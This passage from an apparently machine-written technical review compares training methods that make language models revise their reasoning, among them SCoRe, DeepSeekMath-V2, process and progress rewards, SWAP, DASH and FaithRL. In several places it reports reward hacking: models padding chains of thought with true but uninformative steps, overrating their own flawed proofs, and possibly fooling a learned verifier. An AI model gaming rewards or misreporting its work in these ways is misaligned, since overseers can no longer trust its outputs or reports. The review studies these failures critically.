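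Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured accuracy on MATH again.

| Version | First attempt correct (%) | Second attempt correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| Imitation of successful corrections in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 |

Each part seems to help, but the bonus accounts for only nine of the 500 test problems. The last row is the most useful comparison. Ordinary training on single attempts reached 61.8% with one answer, and SCoRe reached 64.4% with two, so learning to revise added 2.6 points for about twice the computation per question.

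Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision. When they let it keep revising for up to ten attempts in total, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the proof and the self-assessment

SCoRe needs a program that can check a final answer. A mathematical proof often has no such answer, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs and used the grades to train a model that writes them.

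DeepSeekMath-V2 describes a clear case of premature closure. A model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could repair the flaws after the verifier pointed them out, but it did not judge its own work as strictly as the verifier did.

The training has three parts:

1. **The verifier.** Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults and gives a grade *s*′. If the expert's grade is *s*, it earns 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.
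2. **The meta-verifier.** A verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons. A second model, trained on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses, therefore checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. Its score multiplies the verifier's reward.
3. **The generator.** The model writes a proof and then an assessment in the verifier's format, with a grade of its own. The verifier grades the proof, and the meta-verifier scores the assessment.

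With the second check, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned these scores, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so they may overstate the quality of its analyses.

For a correctly formatted response, the generator's reward is

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

where *s* is now the verifier's grade for the proof, *s*′ is the model's own grade and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the assessment, between 0 and 1. The table assumes that *m* is 1.

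| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | For the proof | For the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model that presents a fatally flawed proof as complete earns nothing, while admitting the flaw earns 0.24. In practice, presenting a proof with minor errors as complete earns a little less than the table shows, because an assessment that overlooks real faults should also get a low *m*. Failing on purpose and admitting it earns less than a quarter of what a complete proof does. The model earns the most by repairing a fault before finishing, which can raise the reward from 0.24 to 1, so it has a reason to look for faults while it can still fix them.

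However, the penalty is not especially strict. Suppose a proof is either complete, with probability *p*, or fatally flawed. A model that calls the proof complete earns *p* on average, and one that admits a flaw earns 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*). Calling it complete earns more whenever *p* is above 0.5, and changing the two weights would not move that threshold. A model that is 60% sure of its proof therefore still earns more on average by calling it complete.

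The reward also depends on a verifier that the generator may learn to fool. As the generator improved, Shao and colleagues kept training the verifier on new proofs that were hard to grade. To grade each proof, they sampled many analyses of it and had the meta-verifier check the reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

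### How much computation the proofs took

DeepSeekMath-V2's best-known results come from a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its assessments (preferably ones that had found faults) and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 assessments. A full run produces about 8,000 proofs for one problem and, if every proof is assessed 64 times, about half a million assessments.

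Experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. The two 2024 competitions were about a year old when the paper appeared, so the model may have seen solutions in training.

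The model typically identified the real faults in its proofs for the problems it did not fully solve. This is directly relevant to premature closure, but there were only four such problems in the three competitions.

A smaller experiment tested revision on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model ran 32 separate threads per problem and revised its proof in each until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. Average grades rose substantially with the number of attempts allowed, and the proofs the model rated highest were much better than the average. But the grades came from DeepSeek's own verifier, which was also used to train the generator. The comparison is also between one attempt and up to eight. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens per attempt, 32 threads of eight attempts could use about 33 million tokens on a single problem.

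None of these evaluations includes a version trained without the reward for self-assessment, so they don't show how much that reward contributed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that such a reward helps. It reports that rewarding a model only for verifying its own answers improved its reasoning and made it about as good at solving problems as standard training did.

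### Whether trained revision survives a challenge

SCoRe's second attempt always follows the same neutral instruction. In use, a model may instead receive an argument for a particular answer from a user or another model, and the argument may be wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested this case in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, using Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B trained with their own implementation of SCoRe.

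An outside model wrote an argument against each first answer from the untrained model. Every version of the model then read the same answer and argument and gave a final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B in cases where either the first answer or the argument was right, but not both. "Kept" is the percentage of right answers that the model kept against a wrong argument, and "accepted" is the percentage of right arguments that it followed.

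| Version of Qwen3-8B | Gemini-3.8-flash: kept | Accepted | Claude-Haiku-4.5: kept | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.6 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 90.6 |
| Trained for accuracy only | 28.1 | 97.7 | 22.6 | 90.7 |
| SCoRe | 26.9 | 98.4 | 24.6 | 91.7 |
| Untrained, most common of 64 final answers | 21.6 | 98.9 | 20.4 | 93.7 |
| Self-Disagreement | 78.0 | 73.4 | 62.6 | 70.4 |

SCoRe improved Qwen's first answers from an average of 53.3% to 55.3% over nine benchmarks, but it did not help the model tell a good argument from a bad one. This was a demanding test of transfer, since SCoRe's training never included an opposing argument. Still, the result suggests that the model had learned to respond to one instruction rather than to judge when an answer should change.

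Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, trains directly on arguments. The model answers, argues against its own answer in a separate context, judges whether the opposing answer is correct and then answers again. It never sees the reference answer. A correct first answer and a correct final answer each earn 1 point, and a correct judgment earns 0.4. The model loses 0.5 for abandoning a correct answer and 0.5 for rejecting a correct argument. If the first answer and the opposing one are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2.

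Abbasloo and Cheng write that they had seen models make their first answers worse to exploit a reward for correction. A model gains nothing by doing so under these weights, because being right throughout earns 2.4 points and recovering from two wrong answers earns at most 2.4.

The trained model kept far more of its right answers, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct arguments, which the untrained model had nearly always accepted. Changing its answer less often does not fully explain the improvement, because when Abbasloo and Cheng forced the untrained model to change equally rarely, it still made more mistakes about when to change. Over three rounds of argument on 327 questions, the trained Qwen3-8B was right in every round 70.0% of the time, compared with 52.9% for SCoRe and 50.2% for the untrained model.

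Self-Disagreement corrected few errors. The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 55.6% on the nine benchmarks with its first answers and 55.9% after self-disagreement. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9% and 37.8%. The method mostly prevents a model from abandoning correct answers when challenged. This is useful where people will dispute the model's answers, but it leaves most errors caused by settling on an answer too early uncorrected.

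### Revision against independent samples

A second attempt that revises the first uses computation that could have gone to an independent attempt. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) describes this problem for Self-Refine, a method that prompts a model to criticise and rewrite its answer. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with the most common answer among seven independent attempts. With the same number of tokens, Self-Refine and a similar method, Reflexion, did worse than repeated sampling on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

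Those methods involve no training. The most direct evidence for trained revision still comes from Kumar and colleagues' work on SCoRe. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 first attempts and revising each once improved it by 10.5 points. SCoRe therefore did better than independent attempts with the same number of solutions, which the prompted methods did not, though the result covers only one older model and one kind of problem.

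Later comparisons are less favourable or inconclusive. In *MM-ReCoder*, a version trained on single attempts scored 84.3 for chart quality, while the final revising model scored 84.8 with two attempts and 86.5 with four. The single-attempt version had no extra samples to choose from. In Abbasloo and Cheng's experiment, training Gemma-2 9B for accuracy alone gave 37.0% with one answer, close to the 37.8% Self-Disagreement reached with an answer, a counterargument and a second answer. Their 64-sample vote is inconclusive because the model had read the opposing argument before giving all 64 answers.

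The best use of the budget may also depend on the question. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) cites earlier work by Snell and colleagues that divided computation between sampling and revision according to a problem's predicted difficulty. *SPIRAL* (2026) trains a model to write several independent chains of thought and combine them into one solution, and rewards it for the final result. Each chain starts without a draft, so an early mistake in one cannot affect the others.

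Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare. Proofs have no such answers, so someone or something has to choose among them, even when there are thousands of independent proofs. Even without revision, DeepSeekMath-V2's self-assessment could therefore help pick the best of many first attempts and recognise when none is good enough.

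## Rewarding each step: process reward models and progress rewards

SCoRe rewards whole attempts and DeepSeekMath-V2 grades whole proofs, so neither reward shows which steps raised or lowered it. Process rewards score each step, so they can discourage a false step even when the final answer is correct. Whether they also discourage premature closure depends on what the score measures, because a step can be true without helping to reach the answer.

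### Human labels for steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. Human annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels, and an outcome reward model only on whether the final answers were correct.

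The study measured how often answers were wrong and how often the reasoning behind a right answer contained a mistake. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with faulty reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Final-answer rewards only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
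| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitating human solutions, then final-answer rewards | Outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Imitating human solutions, then process rewards | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Models trained only on final answers got nearly as many problems right, but their reasoning was faulty more often. This is expected, since their reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a derivation. However, the method in the fourth row reached 3.7% without any step labels, so most of the improvement seems to come from imitating human solutions and choosing among many samples. The outcome reward model's scores also agreed better with the annotators' step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The percentages for faulty reasoning are rough. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

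*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Its process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Out of as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the solution it scored highest was correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

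These results show that step labels help select good solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether step rewards change how a model reasons.

### Labels from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with an automatic procedure. A second model continues the solution eight times from the end of each step, and a program checks the eight answers. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise.

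They trained their reward model on the hard labels, which were simpler to use. These labels are lenient because a step counts as good if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. Even if each continuation has only a 10% chance of success, that happens about 57% of the time.

Unlike Lightman's team, they used the reward model to train other models with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

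| Model and test | Before | Trained with an outcome reward model | Trained with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards added 0.8 to 2.4 points to the outcome reward model's results without any human judgement of the steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) makes the general point that a process reward model does not have to learn from step-by-step feedback. But the automatic labels, which come from continuations, measure whether the model can still reach the right answer after a step, whereas the annotators judged whether the step itself was correct.

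### True steps around an answer already chosen

Neither kind of label penalises premature closure as such. In the earlier example, where a jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount, the model might write: "The original price was £100. A 20% discount on £100 is £20. £100 minus £20 is £80, which matches." Every sentence is true, so an annotator should give each one full marks, even though the model chose £100 before doing any arithmetic.

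The automatic labels give the same result. After the first sentence, nearly all continuations would end on £100, so every later sentence would get a high score whether or not it added anything. If the model had opened with £96, both kinds of label could give a low score to a false step in the argument for it. They penalise the early choice only when it leads to a mistake.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* did have a label for steps that add nothing. Annotators marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. In the first phase, they built solutions one step at a time, and these often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. Yet when Lightman and colleagues scored complete solutions, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive. This makes sense for choosing among finished solutions, because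 a neutral step does not make the answer wrong.

In training, the same choice could reward padding. The process version of GRPO calculates a token's advantage by adding up the scores of later steps, so a model can raise it by adding easy, true steps that score above the group's average.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did not use process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. According to a case study of the project in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. *DeepSeek-R1* also says that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the reward model to prevent this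 takes extra resources and complicates training. DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

The developers also gave up on a form of tree search, partly because it needed a model that estimates a partial solution's chance of success, and they found such a model hard to train. Math-Shepherd's soft label estimates nearly the same quantity.

Later work supports the concern about reward hacking, but not the claim that it is inevitable. DeepSeek's own DeepSeekMath-V2 used a learned verifier as its reward for proofs and reached a very high standard. However, it needed repeated retraining and a second model to check the verifier, which is the extra work that the earlier report had warned about. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the opportunities for gaming that checkable answers had removed, and proposes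 checking the steps with programs instead. This works only where a valid step can be defined in a program.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, avoid judging whether a step is correct. They reward a block of reasoning by how much it raises the chance that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop there:

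1. The model writes a chain of thought, and a program divides it into blocks at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
2. After each block, the program ends the thinking and makes the model give its best answer, as in the truncation test.
3. The share of these forced answers that are correct is *p*ⱼ, where *j* is the number of blocks so far.
4. The progress reward for block *j* is *p*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ₋₁.
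5. Training adds the progress rewards, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary outcome reward.

This needs no learned reward model, because a program can check the forced answers. A true but useless block gets no reward, and a block that leads the model away from the right answer gets a negative one.

Over a whole chain of *k* blocks, the intermediate values cancel:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + … + (*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁) = *p*ₖ − *p*₀

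The total is the final chance of a correct answer minus the chance before any reasoning. The table shows this for the jacket problem. The second row is for a different, hypothetical model that already answers £100 nine times in ten without reasoning.

| Chain | Share of correct forced answers | Progress rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out £100 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | +0.2, +0.3, +0.3, +0.1 | +0.9 |
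| Starts and ends on £100 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 | +0.1, 0, −0.1, +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Starts and ends on £96 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | −0.1, 0, +0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 |

A chain that starts with high confidence in the right answer can earn little further reward, while one that starts with high confidence in a wrong answer can earn up to 0.9, but only by correcting it.

The progress reward is weaker than a penalty on premature confidence. The starting value *p*₀ is the same for every response a model writes to a given question, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. If training credits the total to the whole response, the progress reward favours responses with a high final *p*ₖ, much as the outcome reward already does. A chain that jumps to £100 in its first block and then pads gets the same total as one that gets there gradually. Rewarding each block separately would give the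 padding nothing, but it would give the opening guess nearly all of the credit. Telling the two chains apart requires a reward that depends on how *p* changes over the whole response.

### How the training compares stopping with continuing

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Qu and colleagues cut a chain of thought after a random number of blocks and sampled a group of responses from that point. The model answered at once in half of the responses and kept reasoning in the other half. During training, the researchers compared all the responses with one another rather than computing every difference separately.

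Suppose that, of ten responses, five stop at the same point and five continue reasoning. One of those that stop is correct, as are four of those that continue. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The average advantage is +0.6 for the responses that continue and −0.6 for those that stop, so training favours further reasoning from this point. If all ten are correct, every advantage is zero and training favours neither option. If continuing leads to more errors than stopping, training favours stopping.

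This discourages a model from ending its reasoning while more thought would help, which is one form of premature closure, but it does not discourage correct early answers. The method aims more broadly to reduce what Qu and colleagues call cumulative regret. In their tests, this is the area between the curve of forced-answer accuracy and a line at 100%, so a model that is right from the first token has zero regret.

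### Results of the progress reward

They first examined an existing reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on difficult mathematics problems. In chains of 6 to 10 blocks, each block raised the accuracy of the forced answers. In chains of 41 to 45 blocks, accuracy stopped rising and sometimes fell. A majority vote over several answers forced after fewer blocks often did better than letting the model continue.

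They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, from 20 responses per problem. The average covers five mathematics tests.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, no further training | 42.8 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 44.5 | 39.3 | 55.0 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 40.3 | 30.3 | 50.8 |
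| Progress reward added | 47.2 | 39.7 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no further training | 28.7 | 26.0 | 44.9 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 29.8 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| Progress reward added | 30.3 | 29.3 | 47.1 |

The "2-3x relative gain in performance" reported in the abstract compares improvements of 1.4 and 2.2 points from the progress reward with 0.5 and 1.1 points from ordinary GRPO, a difference of about one percentage point. Both models had already been trained extensively, which left less room to improve. GRPO also needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the progress reward to reach the same accuracy. But the progress reward took more computation during training, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

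The length penalty lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points. This fits Qu and colleagues' warning that training a model to succeed in the fewest tokens can make it commit to an answer too early, but lower accuracy does not show when the model settled on its answers. The model trained with the progress reward had the lowest regret on AIME 2025, even when budget forcing extended its reasoning to twice the training limit. Lower regret means that the answers it was forced to give partway through its reasoning were correct more often. A model could achieve that by settling on correct answers sooner, so the experiments do not show that this model committed later.

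### Charging excess length to steps that add nothing

A measure of progress can also serve to shorten the reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a method called SWAP that keeps the steps that raise the probability of the correct answer and penalises the rest. It divides the reasoning into at most 25 steps of roughly 350 tokens. After each step, it computes ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token that the model gives the correct answer. A step's progress is

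Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ)

A step therefore receives a reward only if it raises the value above its previous maximum, so repeatedly losing and recovering the right answer brings no extra reward. The rewards add up to the highest value reached minus the value before any reasoning. If the model already strongly favors the right answer at the start, this total can again only be small.

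SWAP then adds a penalty for length. The target length is the median for the correct responses in the group, which is longer for harder questions. A response that is 50% longer than the target gets a total penalty of 0.5. SWAP divides this penalty among the steps, giving larger shares to those with smaller gains. Each step's share is proportional to exp(−*g*ₖ/τ), where *g*ₖ is the step's change in log-probability and τ sets how unequal the shares are. The table shows a made-up example with three steps and τ = 1.

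| Step | Progress | Share of the penalty | Penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right equation | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.08 | +0.92 |
| Repeats it in other words | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Checks the result again | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.21 |

If a model settles on the right answer in its first step, the remaining steps receive most of the penalty, so training shortens the justification and leaves the early answer in place. Step rewards apply only to correct responses, so a wrong answer chosen early receives only the ordinary outcome penalty. SWAP treats confident, flat stretches of reasoning as waste to remove, whereas a remedy for premature closure would try to make the reasoning affect the answer.

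Step rewards may also penalise useful exploration, since a step can prepare for a later discovery without itself raising the answer's probability. SWAP partly guards against this by crediting each token with the rewards of all later steps as well as its own. This protection is limited, as accuracy on AIME fell sharply when Li and colleagues gave the step rewards more than about 0.4 times the weight of the outcome reward, compared with the 0.3 they used.

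The table compares versions of the method on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged over five mathematics tests.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Outcome reward, length penalty on the whole response | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Step rewards only | 45.4 | 4,004 |
| Outcome and progress rewards, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| The same, length penalty spread evenly over the steps | 53.4 | 4,676 |
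| Full SWAP | 53.4 | 3,486 |

Applying the length penalty to useless steps cut about 1,200 tokens compared with spreading it evenly, but did not raise average accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain appeared without any length penalty. Step rewards alone made the model worse, so rewarding progress did not replace rewarding a correct answer. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8% and halved the number of tokens.

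Li and colleagues found that only 4% of steps raised the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.5, and they take this as a sign of waste. The figure is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because a probability can rise by more than 0.5 only once unless it falls again in between. A 25-step solution with one such rise would already give 4%.

### Penalising drift away from a correct answer

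Reasoning can also continue past a correct answer and end on a wrong one. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this answer drift and train against it with a method called DASH. A program looks for answers that the model writes on its own during its reasoning, such as "the answer is 15", and compares each with the correct one.

Suppose the correct answer is 15 and the model writes 12, then 15, then 15 again, and finally 18. Ordinary GRPO would give the whole response a single negative advantage. DASH divides it at the written answers:

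| Segment | Effect in training |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before the first answer, 12 | Weakly encouraged |
| From 12 to 15 | Encouraged |
| From 15 to 15 | Encouraged less, as a repeated confirmation |
| From 15 to 18 | Discouraged, more strongly towards the end |

A response that drifts also earns partial credit, which is larger if the drift takes up less of the text.

DASH directly rewards a model for abandoning a wrong answer, even when the final answer is wrong. But it gives the model no incentive to delay its first answer. If a response never reaches the correct answer, the reasoning before its first answer has no effect on training. When a model starts with a wrong guess, DASH penalizes only the later segments where the model defends it. The program also can't detect an answer that the model has settled on but not yet written.

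The main tests used a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. DR-GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation and removes a bias related to response length. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 56.95 |
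| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.48 |
| DR-GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.13 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.45 |

The average gains from adding DASH were 0.5 and 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues claim in their conclusion that DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but DR-GRPO without DASH scored 2.8 points higher there. This is awkward because they describe AIME 2025 as the test with the most drift. Gains over GRPO were larger on two other models, at 1.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4.1 on Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Without partial credit for drifting responses, the Nemotron model averaged 54.6%, lower than before training.

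Responses were about as long with DASH as with DR-GRPO alone, but the model explicitly abandoned an approach 1.07 times per response, down from 1.80. This could mean that it switched aimlessly less often or that it was less willing to reconsider. Lee and colleagues favour the first explanation because the trained models often recovered from wrong intermediate answers more frequently than the baselines did.

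### When models pad their reasoning with true statements

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, saw a model exploit step rewards by padding. They trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a given passage, which should support both the answer and every sentence of the reasoning. On a set of news questions, the passage supported 67% of one 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, but it supported every sentence in only 6% of the model's chains of thought. Training this model with outcome-based GRPO improved support for its answers but worsened support for its reasoning.

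FaithRL uses an existing detector of unsupported claims as its process reward model. If the final answer is wrong, the whole response gets −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one gets −1. The models learned to write steps that were "correct yet provide no information gain", which still earned the full reward.

Nie and colleagues therefore added an information-gain penalty. For each supported sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 for the first repetition, 0.4 for the second and so on, until the reward reaches zero. The first four near-copies therefore still earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the penalty reduces the reward for padding but never makes it negative. A separate penalty covers phrases repeated word for word.

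FaithRL also resamples. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the model goes back to just before it and writes a new continuation. The two versions share a beginning, so the difference in their rewards comes from what follows, much as in Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning's comparison between stopping and continuing. The table shows the effect of removing each part, tested on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five sets of questions. Accuracy is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

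| Version | Answers supported by the passage (%) | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| No information-gain penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| No penalty for repeated phrases | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| No resampling | 67.2 | 54.3 |

The information-gain penalty made the smallest difference, about two points in support and one in accuracy. The experiments covered only models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones might exploit the reward in other ways.

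The "information gain" penalty also measures less than its name implies. It compares the wording of sentences but does not measure whether a sentence changes the probability of any answer. If a passage describes a company's founder, headquarters and profits, a model asked about the profits could give the right figure at once and then describe the founder and headquarters. Each sentence would get the full reward because it is supported by the passage and different from the last, whereas a progress reward would be zero for the added sentences.

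## Penalising early confidence in reinforcement learning: progressive confidence shaping

Step rewards can give a guess in the first block of reasoning as much credit as an answer the model works out. Gai and colleagues proposed a reward that depends on when the model becomes confident, citing a correlation between early confidence and faulty reasoning.

### Early confidence and reasoning flaws

Gai and colleagues used the truncation test to sort chains of thought into prematurely and progressively confident ones. OpenAI's o3-mini then split each chain into individual statements and checked each one against the question and the earlier statements. In one flawed chain, a model calculated a molecule's molar weight as about 200 g/mol and chose 402.5 as the closest option, although the list also contained 379.4, which was closer and correct.

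The table gives the average number of critical flaws per chain, meaning flaws that directly affect the final answer.

| Questions | Prematurely confident | Progressively confident | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 3.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.1 |
| LSAT (logic from law school admission tests) | 4.75 | 3.71 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1.1 |

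Counting all flaws gives 0.47 versus 0.17 on CSQA and 2.78 versus 2.50 on GPQA. The association is therefore strong on only one of the four datasets. On MuSR, the group with more flaws changed with the cut-off used to sort the chains.

Wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning, so Gai and colleagues also looked at correct answers alone. On CSQA, 10.0% of the prematurely confident chains had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others. On GPQA, the figures were 71.4% and 56.8%. Wrong answers don't explain the whole association, but difficulty still might, since a model that can't solve a hard question may commit to an answer early and also produce flawed reasoning. A second monitor, DeepSeek-R1, found the same pattern on CSQA (30.0% against 20.4%). It flagged nearly every chain on the other three datasets, so the share of flawed chains did not distinguish the two groups. Gai and colleagues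 report, without giving figures, that the average number of flaws per chain on those datasets still differed in the same direction as with o3-mini.

The association was clearer on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Of 100 chains, 71 were prematurely confident, and 29 of those 71 (41%) had flaws, compared with 4 of the 29 chains (14%) that were not prematurely confident.

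### Whether outcome rewards make it worse

Gai and colleagues also claim that outcome rewards amplify premature confidence, and they describe two forms of it. In the first, the reasoning almost vanishes. A trained model asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229 wrote a single equation, 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, although the left side equals 504. It then repeated the tag that closes its answer 44 times. In the second, the model still writes a long chain of reasoning, but it settles on an answer early and the chain contains more flaws.

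In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), outcome rewards changed the text in the opposite direction. Qwen3 models can work with thinking on or off, and when it is off, the prompt contains an empty reasoning section. Zhu and colleagues trained three of these models with thinking off, rewarding only correct answers. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its use of reflective words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response.

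Most of this gain seems to come from the model's existing thinking mode. A small part of the activations separates thinking from non-thinking mode, and when the researchers reset that part to its original values, 75% of the gain disappeared. When they tripled the weight changes from training, about half of the responses contained an end-of-thinking token, although no reasoning section was open.

The reward had no term for longer reasoning. But when a question had both right and wrong responses, the right ones tended to look slightly more like thinking-mode text, so rewarding correct answers also strengthened that style.

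These results show that outcome rewards don't necessarily make reasoning disappear. They don't refute the claim about premature confidence, because Zhu and colleagues did not measure when the answers became fixed. Longer and more hesitant reasoning can still be a justification for an answer chosen at the start.

Two other papers suggest that outcome rewards do not ensure that a model's answers depend on its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, the chain of thought had little effect on the answer by the end of training, and training the model without any reasoning improved accuracy about as much. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that outcome-reward training made a model's behaviour easier for an observer to follow from its reasoning, but only with some training data, and not because the answers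 came to depend more on the reasoning.

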